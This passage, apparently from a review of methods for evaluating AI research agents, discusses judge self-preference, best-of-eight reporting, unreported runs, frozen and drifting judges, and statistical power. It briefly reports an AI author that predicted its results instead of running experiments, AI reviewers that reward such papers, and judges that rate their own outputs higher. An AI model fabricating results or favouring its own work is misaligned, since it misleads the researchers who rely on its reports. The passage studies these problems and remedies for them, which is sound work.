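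The same approach works on the ResearchArena scores. With each judge's average subtracted, Codex rated its own papers 0.9 points higher than the other two judges did, Claude Code 0.4 higher, and Kimi Code 0.2 higher. This is weak evidence because there are only three judges, and Codex's skill at finding fabricated results may explain part of its 0.9-point gap.

Self-preference varies by judge model. After controlling for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

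Judges may also favour AI-written papers in general. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI reviewer preferred the AI-written paper in 66% of pairings with a human-written paper on the same topic, and the human-written paper in 26%. Human annotators showed no such preference. The AI author had predicted its results instead of running experiments, so the reviewer was rewarding papers without real data.

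Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences. After controlling for paper quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews were not especially lenient towards AI-assisted papers. Those papers had seemed to get special treatment because AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. This leniency still makes agents harder to compare, because it narrows the gap in scores between a poor agent and a decent one.

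Family bias matters most when a contestant is also the judge, as GPT-6 Astra was in *Into the Unknown*.

### Best attempts and missing failures

Suppose an agent's runs average 40 points with a standard deviation of 25. The best of eight runs will score about 1.42 standard deviations above the average, or 76. Reporting that figure would make the agent appear to beat a rival that averages 70. MLRC-Bench reports the best of eight attempts, while FIRE-Bench averages three. Either choice is reasonable, but the first measures how well an agent can do given several attempts, and the second measures how well it typically does.

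Readers can adjust for eight attempts only if the developer reports all eight. In the Discovery Certification Protocol, Ning and colleagues address unreported attempts by fixing the rules and an allowance for statistical error before the first run. They count every audit that starts against that allowance, including those that fail or never finish. The protocol works only if someone other than the developer keeps the list of runs.

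### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed questions | Agents find or remember the answer | Authors must share unpublished work, and the question expires on publication | Outsiders can't check the full logs until then |
| Frozen judge | The scale moves with each update | The designers must store and run an open model | The judge falls behind newer agents |
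| Anchor papers | Nobody can tell whether the judge or the agents changed | About 200 model calls, or days of expert time | Uneven shifts and reordered papers |
| Paired questions | Some questions are easier | Every agent must attempt every question | Agents cannot choose their own questions |
| All attempts reported | Developers publish only successes | Someone must register and store every run | Runs made outside the register |
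| Dated versions | Tasks and rubrics change under one name | Old agents need rerunning on each new version | Developers withdraw old models |

Freezing a judge means keeping a copy of its weights. A company's dated model version is a weaker guarantee, because outsiders can't confirm that the model hasn't changed. Even a frozen judge can become less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge may agree less with people when the material it grades changes, and agents' papers change with every generation of models.

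Zhang and Yang's 200-call audit checks, in order, whether the new judge still spreads its scores, whether it reorders the anchors more than the same judge would between two readings, and whether only the average has moved. The designers then reject the judge, regrade the old papers or adjust the scores. In the GPT-5.4 to 5.5 case, the recommended step was to adjust the scores. In the wider pool, this reduced disagreements between the two judges over whether a proposal passed from 33% to 19% of proposals. The remaining disagreement is a reason to regrade whenever possible.

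Anchors can also show which part of a system changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a judge regularly regrade human-labelled examples while monitoring a stream of new outputs. The anchor scores change if the judge changes, but not if the outputs get worse. When Li replaced the judge with a different Gemini model, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating a 5% significance test after each new result, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, which are much easier to label than research papers.

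### Case evidence or comparable scores?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluations of this kind can't cleanly rank models. Teams run them only a few times, so differences between runs can exceed differences between agents. They recommend treating each result as evidence about a single case. A success shows what an agent can do, and its log shows how the agent did it. They think giving up comparability is worthwhile because the standard conditions that make benchmark scores comparable also make benchmarks less like real work. Zhong and colleagues also decline to treat their own averages as a leaderboard, even though their tasks have fixed metrics.

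Wang and colleagues are more optimistic that open-ended discovery can be evaluated rigorously. FIRE-Bench uses the same questions, answer key and judge for every agent, which removes several of the problems above. Lee and colleagues' rubrics also apply the same written conditions to every agent, but for questions without an answer key.

Whether 15 tasks are enough to compare two agents depends largely on the size of the gap between their scores. With 15 tasks per agent and a standard deviation of 25 points, an unpaired test can detect a difference of about 26 points or more. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the research items and GLM-5.3 passed 44.3%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80.0%, and 15 tasks are too few to tell whether it is worse than GPT-6 Astra.

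Rubrics and anchors can therefore support broad groupings of agents that worked on the same questions, but they do much less for bare topics.
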